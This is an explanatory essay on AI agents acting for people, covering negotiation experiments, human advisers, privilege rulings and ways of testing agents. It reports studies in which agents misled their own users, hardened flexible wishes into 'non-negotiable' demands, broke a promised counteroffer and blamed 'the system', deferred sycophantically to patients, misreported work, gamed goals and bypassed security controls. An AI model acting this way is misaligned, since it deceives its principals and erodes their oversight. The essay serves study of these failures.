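A person can also use AI in a negotiation without letting it bargain alone. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain et al., 2026) compared three arrangements in an online experiment with 243 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips whose value differed between players, and each player earned a bonus based on their gains.

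Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. In Advisor mode, the AI suggested a move, and the player could change it. In Coach mode, the player drafted a move first and the AI commented. In Delegate mode, the AI made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could also act without the AI on any turn.

When asked what they would use next time, 44% of people chose the Advisor, 19% chose the Delegate, 15% chose the Coach and 21% wanted no AI. One person who preferred the Advisor liked that they "still have full control".

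Groups seemed to do best with the Delegate. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain, and access to the Delegate was associated with an improvement of 8.4 percentage points. The other two modes brought little or no improvement. The researchers call the Delegate's improvement significant in the paper's abstract, but it isn't after they correct for making three comparisons (adjusted p = 0.10). Because the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, participants weren't randomly assigned to have AI or not.

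Zhu, Thain and colleagues blame a "human filter", meaning that players often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and returned to cautious swaps, such as one chip for one chip. In Advisor games, accepted trades that began with an AI suggestion created about 20% more value for the two traders than trades people proposed on their own.

The filter is probably only part of the explanation. In Delegate games, the trades people proposed without the AI were also better than those in the other modes. The researchers think the Delegate's offers improved trading for everyone, but players chose when to use it and may have kept the easier turns for themselves. Time pressure also favoured the Delegate. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and waiting for the AI took more than ten seconds, leaving less time to read its advice.

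The main reason for a person to step in is that the agent has misunderstood what they want. The chip game also removes that reason, because the AI had the exact value of every chip to its player. The tenant's agent has no such information about a reference, so when the tenant makes a change that looks like a mistake to the agent, they may be protecting something it was never told about. Full delegation makes more sense for a second-hand lamp, where the price is nearly all that matters.

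### What changes when the user is there

Staying in touch with an agent during a negotiation seems like a sensible compromise. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 by running 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including selling a car, agreeing on a service contract and dividing camping supplies.

In the first version, the agent received the user's preferences in writing and bargained alone. In the second, it could talk privately with a simulated user (GPT-5.6 Terra) before and during the negotiation, and it needed the user's consent to a final deal. The other side had no user present in either version.

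Agents with a user won 13.7% more on average than agents working alone. More information doesn't explain the gain, since the agents working alone had all the user's preferences from the start. Two other versions help show where the gain came from.

| How the user took part | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled or wrongly pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Talked throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
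| Talked at the start, then left it to the agent | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Always replied with something like "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |

About half the gain came from the opening conversation, so a short interview before the first offer may help even users who don't want to follow the whole negotiation. Users who only approved the agent's proposals gained nothing. Agents with an active user made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9, and usually conceded in smaller steps.

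The benefit was largest in games where two sides were dividing money or agreeing on a price. There was no clear benefit in two games where players divided several kinds of goods that each player valued differently. The deposit dispute resembles both kinds of game, because it is about money but the tenant may want to accept less to settle sooner. An agent that only bargains harder could miss a deal that suits both sides.

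Agents also misrepresented their users more often in runs with a user. They presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand, which Pan and colleagues call "preference hardening", in 17.35% of these runs, compared with 2.92% of runs without a user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against making up a tougher limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Hardening was only weakly related to payouts, so users gained little from it.

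This could hurt the tenant. If the agent told the landlord that $1,200 was non-negotiable, she might stop replying, even though the tenant would have taken $1,000. An instruction such as "ask for $1,200, but don't say it's final" might help, but the user in that example gave a similar warning and the agent ignored it.

The agents misled their own users too. In about 13% of runs with an active user, an agent misreported the negotiation or left out an important alternative. One pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, which the seller had never said. Another told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

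Models differed widely in how often they misled or wrongly pressured their users. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 50.0% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Misconduct towards the other side was rarer, but it rose from 2.6% to 5.5% of runs when a user was present. Longer negotiations accounted for about a third of that increase. None of this behaviour was associated with better payouts.

The users were simulated and another model judged the transcripts, so the rates may differ with real people. An agent working alone also has no user to mislead, so the 14.3% doesn't show that it would have been more honest. But the result shows a weakness in asking for approval before a deal. The tenant can refuse a bad offer only if the agent describes it correctly, and in these games the user never saw the two agents' conversation.

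Software could prevent many misunderstandings of a landlord's position by showing the tenant her message next to the agent's summary. If the agent wrote "She won't go above $900," the tenant could read her email and see that she had offered $900 and asked what the tenant thought.

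## Passing a person's wishes to and through professional advisers

A tenant who can't settle a dispute with a landlord may turn to a lawyer or a housing adviser. A personal agent can choose the adviser, brief them for the tenant, or do the adviser's job itself. The adviser can also instruct an agent on the tenant's behalf.

| Arrangement | What it needs | When a layperson probably does better with it |
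|---|---|---|
| The agent briefs a human adviser | An accurate account, and a way for the adviser to check it with the client | The facts are scattered and time with the adviser is short |
| The adviser instructs an agent for the client | An adviser who asks what the client wants and checks the agent's work | The client doesn't know the field well enough to instruct or check an agent |
| The agent chooses the adviser | Information about how each adviser works, and no hidden commission | The client can't tell advisers apart |
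| The agent replaces the adviser | Competence in the field, and good questions | The job is routine and mistakes are cheap to fix, or the client would otherwise have no adviser |

An agent also needs authority to choose an adviser. Kolt asks whether an AI agent may delegate to others, human or AI. The *Restatement* lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the agent has authority to do so. "Get my deposit back" hardly covers hiring a lawyer at $300 an hour, so the hypothetical tenant's agent should suggest a few advisers and let the tenant choose.

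### How well people know what others want

Human advisers also lose some of what their clients want. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied over 10,000 Canadian financial advisers and their 800,000 clients, measuring how much of each client's portfolio was in equities, a rough guide to its risk.

The advisers responded to their clients' risk tolerance, with the least tolerant clients holding about 40% in equities and the most tolerant about 80%. But everything on record about the clients, including their risk tolerance, age, income and financial knowledge, explained only 12% of the variation in portfolio risk. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and the two together explained 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share in equities by 20 percentage points.

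Foerster and colleagues tested whether clients simply pick advisers who share their tastes by looking at clients who had to switch because their adviser had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved towards what the new adviser's other clients held. In a 2014 draft, they also reported that an adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of a client's, even after they allowed for the client's characteristics.

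The advised portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than life-cycle funds, which reduce risk automatically as the investor ages. On $50,000, the difference is $750 a year. If a portfolio mostly reflects the adviser's own taste, the client might do as well with the fund, and replacing the adviser with software can make sense. For a client who still wants a person, an agent could ask several advisers how they would invest for the same made-up client, because the advisers' habits may matter more than anything on the client's form.

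Doctors also misjudge what patients want. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites findings that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors believed that 96% of those considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did.

Mulley and colleagues call this a "preference misdiagnosis" and use two imagined patients to explain why nobody notices it. Linda has breast surgery because of a laboratory mix-up, and the hospital immediately opens an inquiry. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, really does have cancer and accepts her doctor's advice to have surgery. She then learns that a friend chose hormone therapy and realizes that she would have too. Her hospital records a successful operation. A lawyer who recovered the tenant's $1,200 with a threatening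 letter would probably also record a success.

Patients often change their minds once they understand the options. A decision aid is a tool that explains the choices. In a Toronto trial of patients with stable angina, 75% of those without a decision aid preferred surgical treatment, compared with 58% of those with one. (Mulley and Elwyn both had ties to organizations that develop such aids.) An agent's brief can therefore report a client's wish accurately and still mislead the adviser if the client formed that wish before learning the alternatives.

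### Relatives do only moderately well

Family members often decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. The standard review of how accurately they do so, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covers 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and relatives or other chosen representatives tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, add that representatives chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin, and that several studies found doctors even less accurate.

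A high percentage can also say little about how well a relative knows the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, relatives predicted 76.5% of patients' choices correctly. Statisticians use a measure called kappa to compare such agreement with chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one scenario, 97.5% of the 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug, and 97.5% of the relatives predicted that the patient would. The predictions were right 96% of the time, but always predicting yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa was only 0.18 because the two sets of answers would have matched 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²) even if they had been unrelated.

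It's unclear whether discussing the choice beforehand helps relatives predict it accurately. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that reports a median accuracy of 71%, includes two studies from the 1990s that did find a benefit. In one, relatives were more accurate if they had listened to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which earlier conversations only made relatives less likely to answer that they didn't know.

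That last result suggests a risk that a personal agent that has read three years of the tenant's email will answer more of an adviser's questions on the tenant's behalf without answering them much better.

### Predicting a choice instead of asking

Several teams have tried to build software that predicts patients' wishes more accurately than their relatives do. Shalowitz and colleagues matched relatives' accuracy with a simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than average.

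Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third included more of the person's own preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

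Language models have produced similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, examples of patients' choices and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences. Patients with unusual preferences are harder to predict, and they have the most to lose from a guess based on other patients' choices.

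In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose training a language model on material by or about one patient to predict that patient's choices. They admit that its predictions would be hard to check, because patients who die can't confirm them and those who recover may have changed. The best available test is to compare the predictions with what healthy people say about imagined cases, which is how researchers already test relatives' predictions.

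Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model that predicts a patient's wishes from their messages adds little. If the messages contain good evidence of what the patient wanted, relatives and doctors can read them directly, in context. If the messages lack that evidence, the model will produce a plausible answer based on other people. It seems right that relatives and doctors should see the messages themselves, but somebody still has to find the relevant ones among thousands, and software is good at that.

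The tenant can be reached by phone and asked what they want, so a prediction of their wishes is mostly useful as a first draft. Earp and colleagues mention a similar proposal, in which the model fills in a person's instructions for future care while the person can still correct them. An agent could likewise draft the tenant's priorities for the housing adviser and let the tenant change them.

### Whether advisers' duties reach the agent

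Professional rules require advisers to ask their clients. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. A lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case, consult the client about how to pursue them, and explain enough for the client to decide sensibly. The client decides whether to accept a settlement, so the tenant's lawyer would have to tell the tenant about a $900 offer even if the lawyer thought it was too low.

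Since 2020, US brokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers have had to act in the customer's best interest, taking into account factors such as age, goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and any risk that the doctor knows or should know matters to that particular patient.

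Requiring advisers to question their clients doesn't ensure that the answers affect the advice. The Canadian firms had their clients' risk tolerance on file, but who the adviser was still explained more of the variation in advice than risk tolerance did.

These duties bind licensed people and regulated firms. A general-purpose agent doesn't take on a lawyer's duties by drafting a legal letter, although its provider may have obligations under consumer law. When a regulated adviser uses an agent, however, the adviser's duties cover that use. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to their use of generative AI, and the US securities regulator holds automated investment advisers to the same basic duty to clients as human ones. Laypeople with a lot at stake therefore have a good reason to let the adviser instruct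 the agent.

An adviser who deals with a client's AI agent still owes their duty to the client. A lawyer who receives the instruction "accept the $900" from a tenant's agent should confirm it with the tenant. A doctor who explains a risk only to a patient's agent has not informed the patient.

### What two steps can lose

Suppose the tenant has five requirements: recover the $1,200, keep the reference, avoid threats, spend no more than $50, and approve any offer personally. The agent passes them to a housing adviser, who then acts on them. If each requirement has a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, all five survive the first step with probability

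0.9⁵ = 59%.

All five survive both steps with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

Suppose somebody reads the brief back to the tenant at each step, and the tenant catches half of what that step lost. Each requirement then survives a step with probability 0.95, and the chance that all five survive both steps is 0.95¹⁰ = 60%. Reading back at both steps roughly makes up for the extra step.

A single read-back at the end would work about as well. Without any checks, each requirement survives both steps with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the tenant then catches half of the missing requirements, that probability rises to 0.905, and all five survive with probability 0.905⁵ = 61%. If the tenant has patience for only one check, the adviser should do it just before acting.

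The calculation assumes that requirements are lost independently, but losses probably cluster, since an adviser who skims the brief may miss three requirements at once. In the extreme case, where each step keeps either all five requirements or none, all five would survive two steps 81% of the time. On average, about four survive either way. The 0.9 chance of surviving each step is also invented, and a requirement like "don't sour things with her" probably survives less often than "$1,200".

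Expecting people to catch half the losses may be optimistic too, because they have more trouble noticing a missing line than a wrong one. They may also hesitate to correct a professional. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a difference in rank or experience so large that people stop speaking up. It can also lead the senior person to overestimate what the junior one knows. A housing adviser could reduce the gradient's effect by asking "What have I left out?" instead of "Is that right?"

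### What AI intake adds and invents

In the Boston clinic trial of AI intake described earlier, the agent summarized what patients told it and invited corrections. This summary matters a great deal because an adviser may read nothing else.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) measures how often an AI interviewer makes things up. Clinicians played patients in 60 encounters with a specially trained agent and 60 with the model it was based on. Evaluators looked for details the AI had invented during the interview, and for summaries that said a patient had reported or denied a symptom nobody had discussed. They found such errors in one encounter with the trained agent and five with the base model.

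This difference could easily be due to chance. A fair coin tossed six times would split five to one, or more unevenly, about 22% of the time. One error in 60 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%, which would be high for a document that guides treatment.

A false denial in a brief is especially dangerous because it stops the adviser from asking about the issue. If the agent writes "no damage reported" without having asked the tenant about damage, the adviser may write a confident letter that the landlord can disprove with a photograph. A brief should therefore distinguish "the tenant says no" from "not asked".

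When an adviser uses a model to work out a recommendation, the model's own leanings affect the result. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests how models respond when a patient's case includes a statement of what the patient values. Statements about wanting to live longer, avoid risk or use natural treatments shifted the recommendations, but the models also differed from one another. On a scale of how aggressive the recommended treatment was, GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 in a cardiology case and 3.0 in a cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 2.0 in both. Two cases are too few to characterize a model, but the differences resemble those among the Canadian advisers, who responded to their clients from different starting points.

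The same could happen in law or finance. If a lawyer and the lawyer's AI system both lean towards litigation, a client who mildly prefers to settle may never see a settlement letter. The lawyer can guard against this by asking the system to draft the best case for each option before revealing their own preference.

### Whether a court can read the conversation

A client may tell an agent things they would tell a lawyer only in confidence. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally lets a client keep confidential conversations with a lawyer out of court. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that neither protected one defendant's conversations with Claude. The ruling appeared to be the first of its kind in the country.

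The defendant was an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared their contents with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 such documents when they searched his home. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave several reasons why the privilege didn't apply:

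- Claude is not a lawyer, and recognized privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties.
- The conversations were not confidential, because the privacy policy then in force let Anthropic use them for training and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
- The defendant had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. His lawyers argued that he had used it in order to talk to them, but they had not told him to. What mattered was therefore whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff thought this was perhaps a closer question.

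Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Anything privileged that his lawyers had told him lost its protection when he typed it into Claude. The work product doctrine did not protect the documents either, because his lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

Other cases could be decided differently. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed their client to use Claude, Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional working for them, and the privilege can cover such a professional's help. *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), by the US law firm Venable, rejects the view that any use of AI in a legal matter gives up privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that business versions of AI tools that promise confidentiality may be treated differently, and lists another decision,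 *Warner v. Gilbarco*, as protecting work product made with AI.

Courts don't all agree on whether chatbot consultations are privileged. *You Consulted AI Before Going to a Lawyer* (Gil, 2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court held a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute to be privileged. Until higher courts settle this, people should assume that an opponent may be able to see what they tell a consumer chatbot. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarizes a *Washington Post* report that companies and other opponents in civil cases can seek these records, as the government can.

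Advisers' own use of AI can also become evidence. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a federal judge held that the prompts an expert witness's team had used to select documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions. The rules therefore required the team to disclose the prompts, but it had not kept a complete record of them. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point for AI* (Smith, 2026) describes a ruling that parties may not upload the other side's confidential papers to an AI tool unless its provider has agreed by contract not to train on them.

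A client's instructions are therefore more likely to be privileged if the lawyer instructs the agent than if the client prepares a brief alone. Few landlords would go to court to get a tenant's chat history in a $1,200 dispute. Even so, the tenant can easily leave the lowest acceptable figure out of the chat and tell the adviser by phone, which also keeps the agent from revealing it to the landlord. Communications with an adviser who isn't a lawyer may not be privileged at all, so the tenant should ask.

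### Relatives, librarians and caseworkers

Many people who struggle with technology get help from someone they know. Maria Bakardjieva, who studied how people learned to use the internet at home, called such a helper a "warm expert", someone who understands both the technology and the learner's life. A daughter might run an agent for her father, while a librarian or caseworker might run one for a stranger.

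A helper can also get the person's wishes wrong. If the daughter predicts her father's wishes as accurately as relatives predict patients' wishes, she will be wrong about a third of the time, and the agent may not correct her. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests whether AI advisers switch to a worse treatment when the person talking to them prefers it. By the fifth turn, the models had switched in 45.3% of conversations when a patient expressed the preference, compared with 14.5% when the patient stayed neutral. The figures for caregivers were almost the same, at 44.7% and 15.2%. The cases stated the patient's own preferences whoever was speaking, but the models deferred to caregivers about as often as to patients.

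A helper should therefore let the person answer in their own words where possible, and make clear when an answer is not in the person's own words, for example "My father hasn't said, but I think he'd rather settle." An agent that knows it is talking to a helper should ask to hear from the person before it sends or accepts anything.

If the daughter uses her own account, the agent may apply preferences it remembers from her to her father's dispute, and write to his landlord in the brisk tone she uses with phone companies. Her father should have his own account, or she should turn memory off. If he uses a library computer, he also needs to log out and revoke the agent's access to his email before he leaves.

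A caseworker may know the local rules on deposits and deal with the same landlord every month, but may reuse the last client's instructions to save time. A librarian can show someone how to use an agent and find an official source, but usually shouldn't recommend a legal strategy. Either could help a lot just by reading the agent's summary aloud and asking the person what is missing.

### A brief for the tenant's housing adviser

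The invented tenant's agent could send something like this:

> The tenant's AI agent drafted this brief, and the tenant read and corrected it on June 2. Please go over the main points with the tenant by phone before you act. The tenant wants to recover a $1,200 deposit from Dana Cole, their landlord until March. The tenant's words were "Get my deposit back from my landlord" and "Don't sour things with her, she still has to write my reference." The reference matters more to the tenant than the last few hundred dollars. The tenant might take less for quick payment and will discuss a figure with you directly. The lease, dated photos and the inspection report that both sides signed on moving day are attached. In an email, Cole says she will keep $150 for a broken blind. The tenant doesn't remember whether they agreed to this, and the agent has not asked about any other damage. Please tell us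 when Cole had to return the deposit, whether there is a penalty for missing that date, whether we could mention it without damaging the relationship, and what options the tenant has not considered. Please don't threaten Cole or mention court. The tenant can spend $50 in total, and only the tenant can agree to a fee, approve a letter or accept an offer.

The quotations let the adviser compare the agent's summary with what the tenant said. The questions cover what the tenant can't be expected to know. The last one gives the adviser a reason to suggest an option such as free mediation, which might change what the tenant wants.

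The adviser also learns from the brief that the agent hasn't asked about other damage. If the adviser has only 20 minutes with the tenant, asking about this is a good place to start, since a stain on the carpet could change the whole letter. The adviser should use the last few minutes to read the plan back to the tenant.

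## Testing whether the agent did what the person meant

An adviser or agent can do the wrong thing even with a perfect brief, so somebody has to check the result. The usual checks are whether the agent finished the task and whether the user is satisfied. Neither measures fidelity, which is how closely the agent's actions match what the person wanted.

| What happens in the invented tenant's case | Task finished | Tenant satisfied | Faithful |
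|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recovers $1,200 by threatening to sue, and the tenant doesn't yet know that the reference is gone | Yes | Yes | No |
| The tenant accepts $900 within a week, but the test requires $1,200 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent politely recovers $1,200, but its many questions annoy the tenant | Yes | No | Yes |

When people can't see what they lost, their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the agent did what they meant. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, people with weaker agents rated their deals as fair as everyone else did.

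Task completion often doesn't match user satisfaction either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The test's software passes a run if the company's database ends up exactly as expected. People judged 70.6% of the failed runs successful, and 33% of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful.

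Some of the failed runs may have solved the problem in a valid way that the test's designers hadn't expected. In others, participants may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong booking. They were also playing a role, so they judged whether the agent had met somebody else's wishes.

To measure fidelity, testers need a record of what the person wanted, made before anyone knows the result. A simple score is

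fidelity = points for the wishes the agent respected / points for all the wishes that applied.

Suppose the invented tenant divides ten points among four wishes: four for keeping the reference, three for getting the money ($900 counts if it comes quickly), two for avoiding threats and one for spending no more than $50. An agent that pays $75 to file a court claim, recovers $1,200 and loses the reference scores 3 out of 10. An agent that threatens court once but does everything else right gets a high score of 8, even though the tenant had ruled out threats. Testers should therefore also report how often the agent broke at least one firm limit.

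### What experienced users report

Few researchers test whether an agent did what the person meant. *Babysitting AI Agents*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, identified 214 influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar items on the ways AI systems fail users. Only 20 dealt with agents that act for a user and have to meet that user's expectations.

The researchers started from users' complaints. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. They didn't count cases where the agent couldn't solve the problem. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds and seven groups.

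| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping early | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Departing from instructions or a sensible plan | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | The agent says it updated 15 files but missed one |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a serious step without asking |
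| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and reservation times |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | The agent marks support tickets as resolved before customers confirm it |

These shares don't show how common each failure is, because people tend to post about experiences that are unusual or infuriating. So the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. They first asked each person to describe a time an agent had let them down. Only 36 people described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. This time, at least one person recognized each of the 23 kinds. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it,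 but nobody had mentioned it at the start. A tester who asks only "Did anything go wrong?" will therefore miss many failures.

Participants also rated how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more severe failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). Severe failures that they expected to miss included the agent bypassing a security control, taking a serious step without asking, and claiming to have done work it hadn't done.

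These ratings record what people expected to notice, and nobody tested whether they would. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. People also can't report a failure they never noticed. Only one of 14 people reported an agent exposing information, which could mean that this is rare or that people usually miss it.

The study provides little evidence about laypeople. Most of the posts came from communities about coding or running AI models, and the researchers found no sizeable communities for uses such as administrative work. Of the 73 people surveyed, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and 60% had a master's, professional or doctoral degree. Respondents averaged 4.73 on a five-point scale of how often they used agents.

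So it remains unknown which failures laypeople encounter most, how many they notice and whether they would find the same ones serious. They probably notice fewer than the participants did. One participant had learned to inspect every change to the code instead of trusting the agent's summary, and few laypeople could do that. Laypeople may also give agents simpler errands, which leave less room for some of these failures.

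### When a model plays the user

Recruiting laypeople takes time and money, so many researchers have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tested how well this works by repeating their medical trial with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words and not make up symptoms. They then ran 300 conversations.

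The simulated patients chose the best course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the course of action.

Simulated patients mostly didn't struggle with the same scenarios as real people, which limits their usefulness. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated patients' scores for naming conditions had no relationship with real people's scores.

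Simulators also make customer service look easier than it is. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and the highest rate was 77.8%. Real people wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give names, dates and order numbers before the agent asked.

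Simulated users can make an agent look either worse or better than it is with real people, so testers can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from every result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the first gap may be luck, because the researchers chose those tasks after only five simulated runs, and the agent would probably have done better on some of them in a sixth.

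Results also depend on which model plays the user. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Simulated users supplied the answers in LHAW, AppWorld-UL, AuthorizationBench and Pan and colleagues' negotiations, so the percentages reported earlier for these studies may not apply to real people. Comparisons between agents tested with the same simulated user are probably more reliable, though one agent may score higher only because it suits that simulator better.

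Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is a sensible compromise for a company choosing between models, but claims about what happens to laypeople still need to be tested with laypeople.

### More realistic simulated users

Researchers are trying to make simulated users behave more like people. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in which a general-purpose assistant playing a user conveys the task accurately but sounds too polished, while a model trained on real users' messages sounds natural but leaves out parts of the task.

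The researchers first trained their simulator, UserLM-2.0, on real conversations with chatbots. They then rewarded it for conveying the task and for passing as a real user to a second model that classifies users as real or simulated. They keep retraining the second model so that UserLM-2.0 can't rely on one trick. In tests, 46.2% of its conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying the task description, and passed as human to at least one of three detectors.

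This is a big improvement, but the definition of a valid conversation poses a problem for testing agents with laypeople. Bean's participants often left out important symptoms, and a simulator rewarded for conveying everything won't reproduce that mistake, however natural it sounds.

*MIMESIS* (2026) comes closer by training simulated users to behave in 13 ways that make an agent's job harder, such as keeping their criteria to themselves, gradually changing their requirements, and answering questions unhelpfully. The simulated users practise these behaviours in customer-support scenarios, so someone would still have to check whether they make the mistakes a tenant would.

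Simulated users are difficult to check. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing methods for evaluating them by introducing ten faults, such as telling the simulated users to approve broken work or to favour one agent. No method caught more than six of the faults, and none caught the favouritism. Some overall scores even rose when the simulated users approved broken work.

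The researchers' own method caught all ten faults, but they had designed both the faults and the method. It checks whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, whether its simulated users behave like real users as a group, and whether each simulated user keeps the goal, limits and manner of the person it represents. They used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none came first on all three checks.

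### Visa's shopping test

If a test's designers write down what a simulated user wants, they can measure whether an agent does it. Visa (2026) did this in a benchmark released on November 5. It tested 22 models from 12 companies on 15 shopping challenges, with three attempts at each, or 990 runs in total. The models failed 42.8% of the runs.

In the test described in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), the shopper was also an AI agent, which mentioned some of its needs and withheld others. One shopper wanted a television that worked with a child's games console, supported a particular picture format and came with a 30-day return window. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement on the shopper's list and then make the right decision, which could mean buying nothing.

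Under this rule, a model that bought a suitable television without asking about the return window would fail, so the 42.8% failure rate is not the share of shoppers who got the wrong product. Visa reports that 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. That is about 23% of all runs, and some of those purchases may have suited the shopper by luck.

The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts and the worst passed 28.9%. Each model had only 45 attempts, so the best scores have a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. The third-placed model, a version of Claude, passed 76%, so these results don't show that it was worse than the two above it.

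Visa also found that models passed all three attempts at a challenge 34.2% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, the figure would be only about 19%, so models seem fairly consistent in which challenges they pass and fail. Still, a shopper who has had one good result can't count on getting another.

Visa has a commercial interest in the subject because it earns money from card payments and sells tools for purchases by AI agents. It benefits if people see a trust problem that its products could help solve, and also if they eventually let agents shop for them. Anyone can watch replays of the runs on Visa's website, which makes the results easier to check. The benchmark doesn't yet cover checkout or payment, which are closest to Visa's business.

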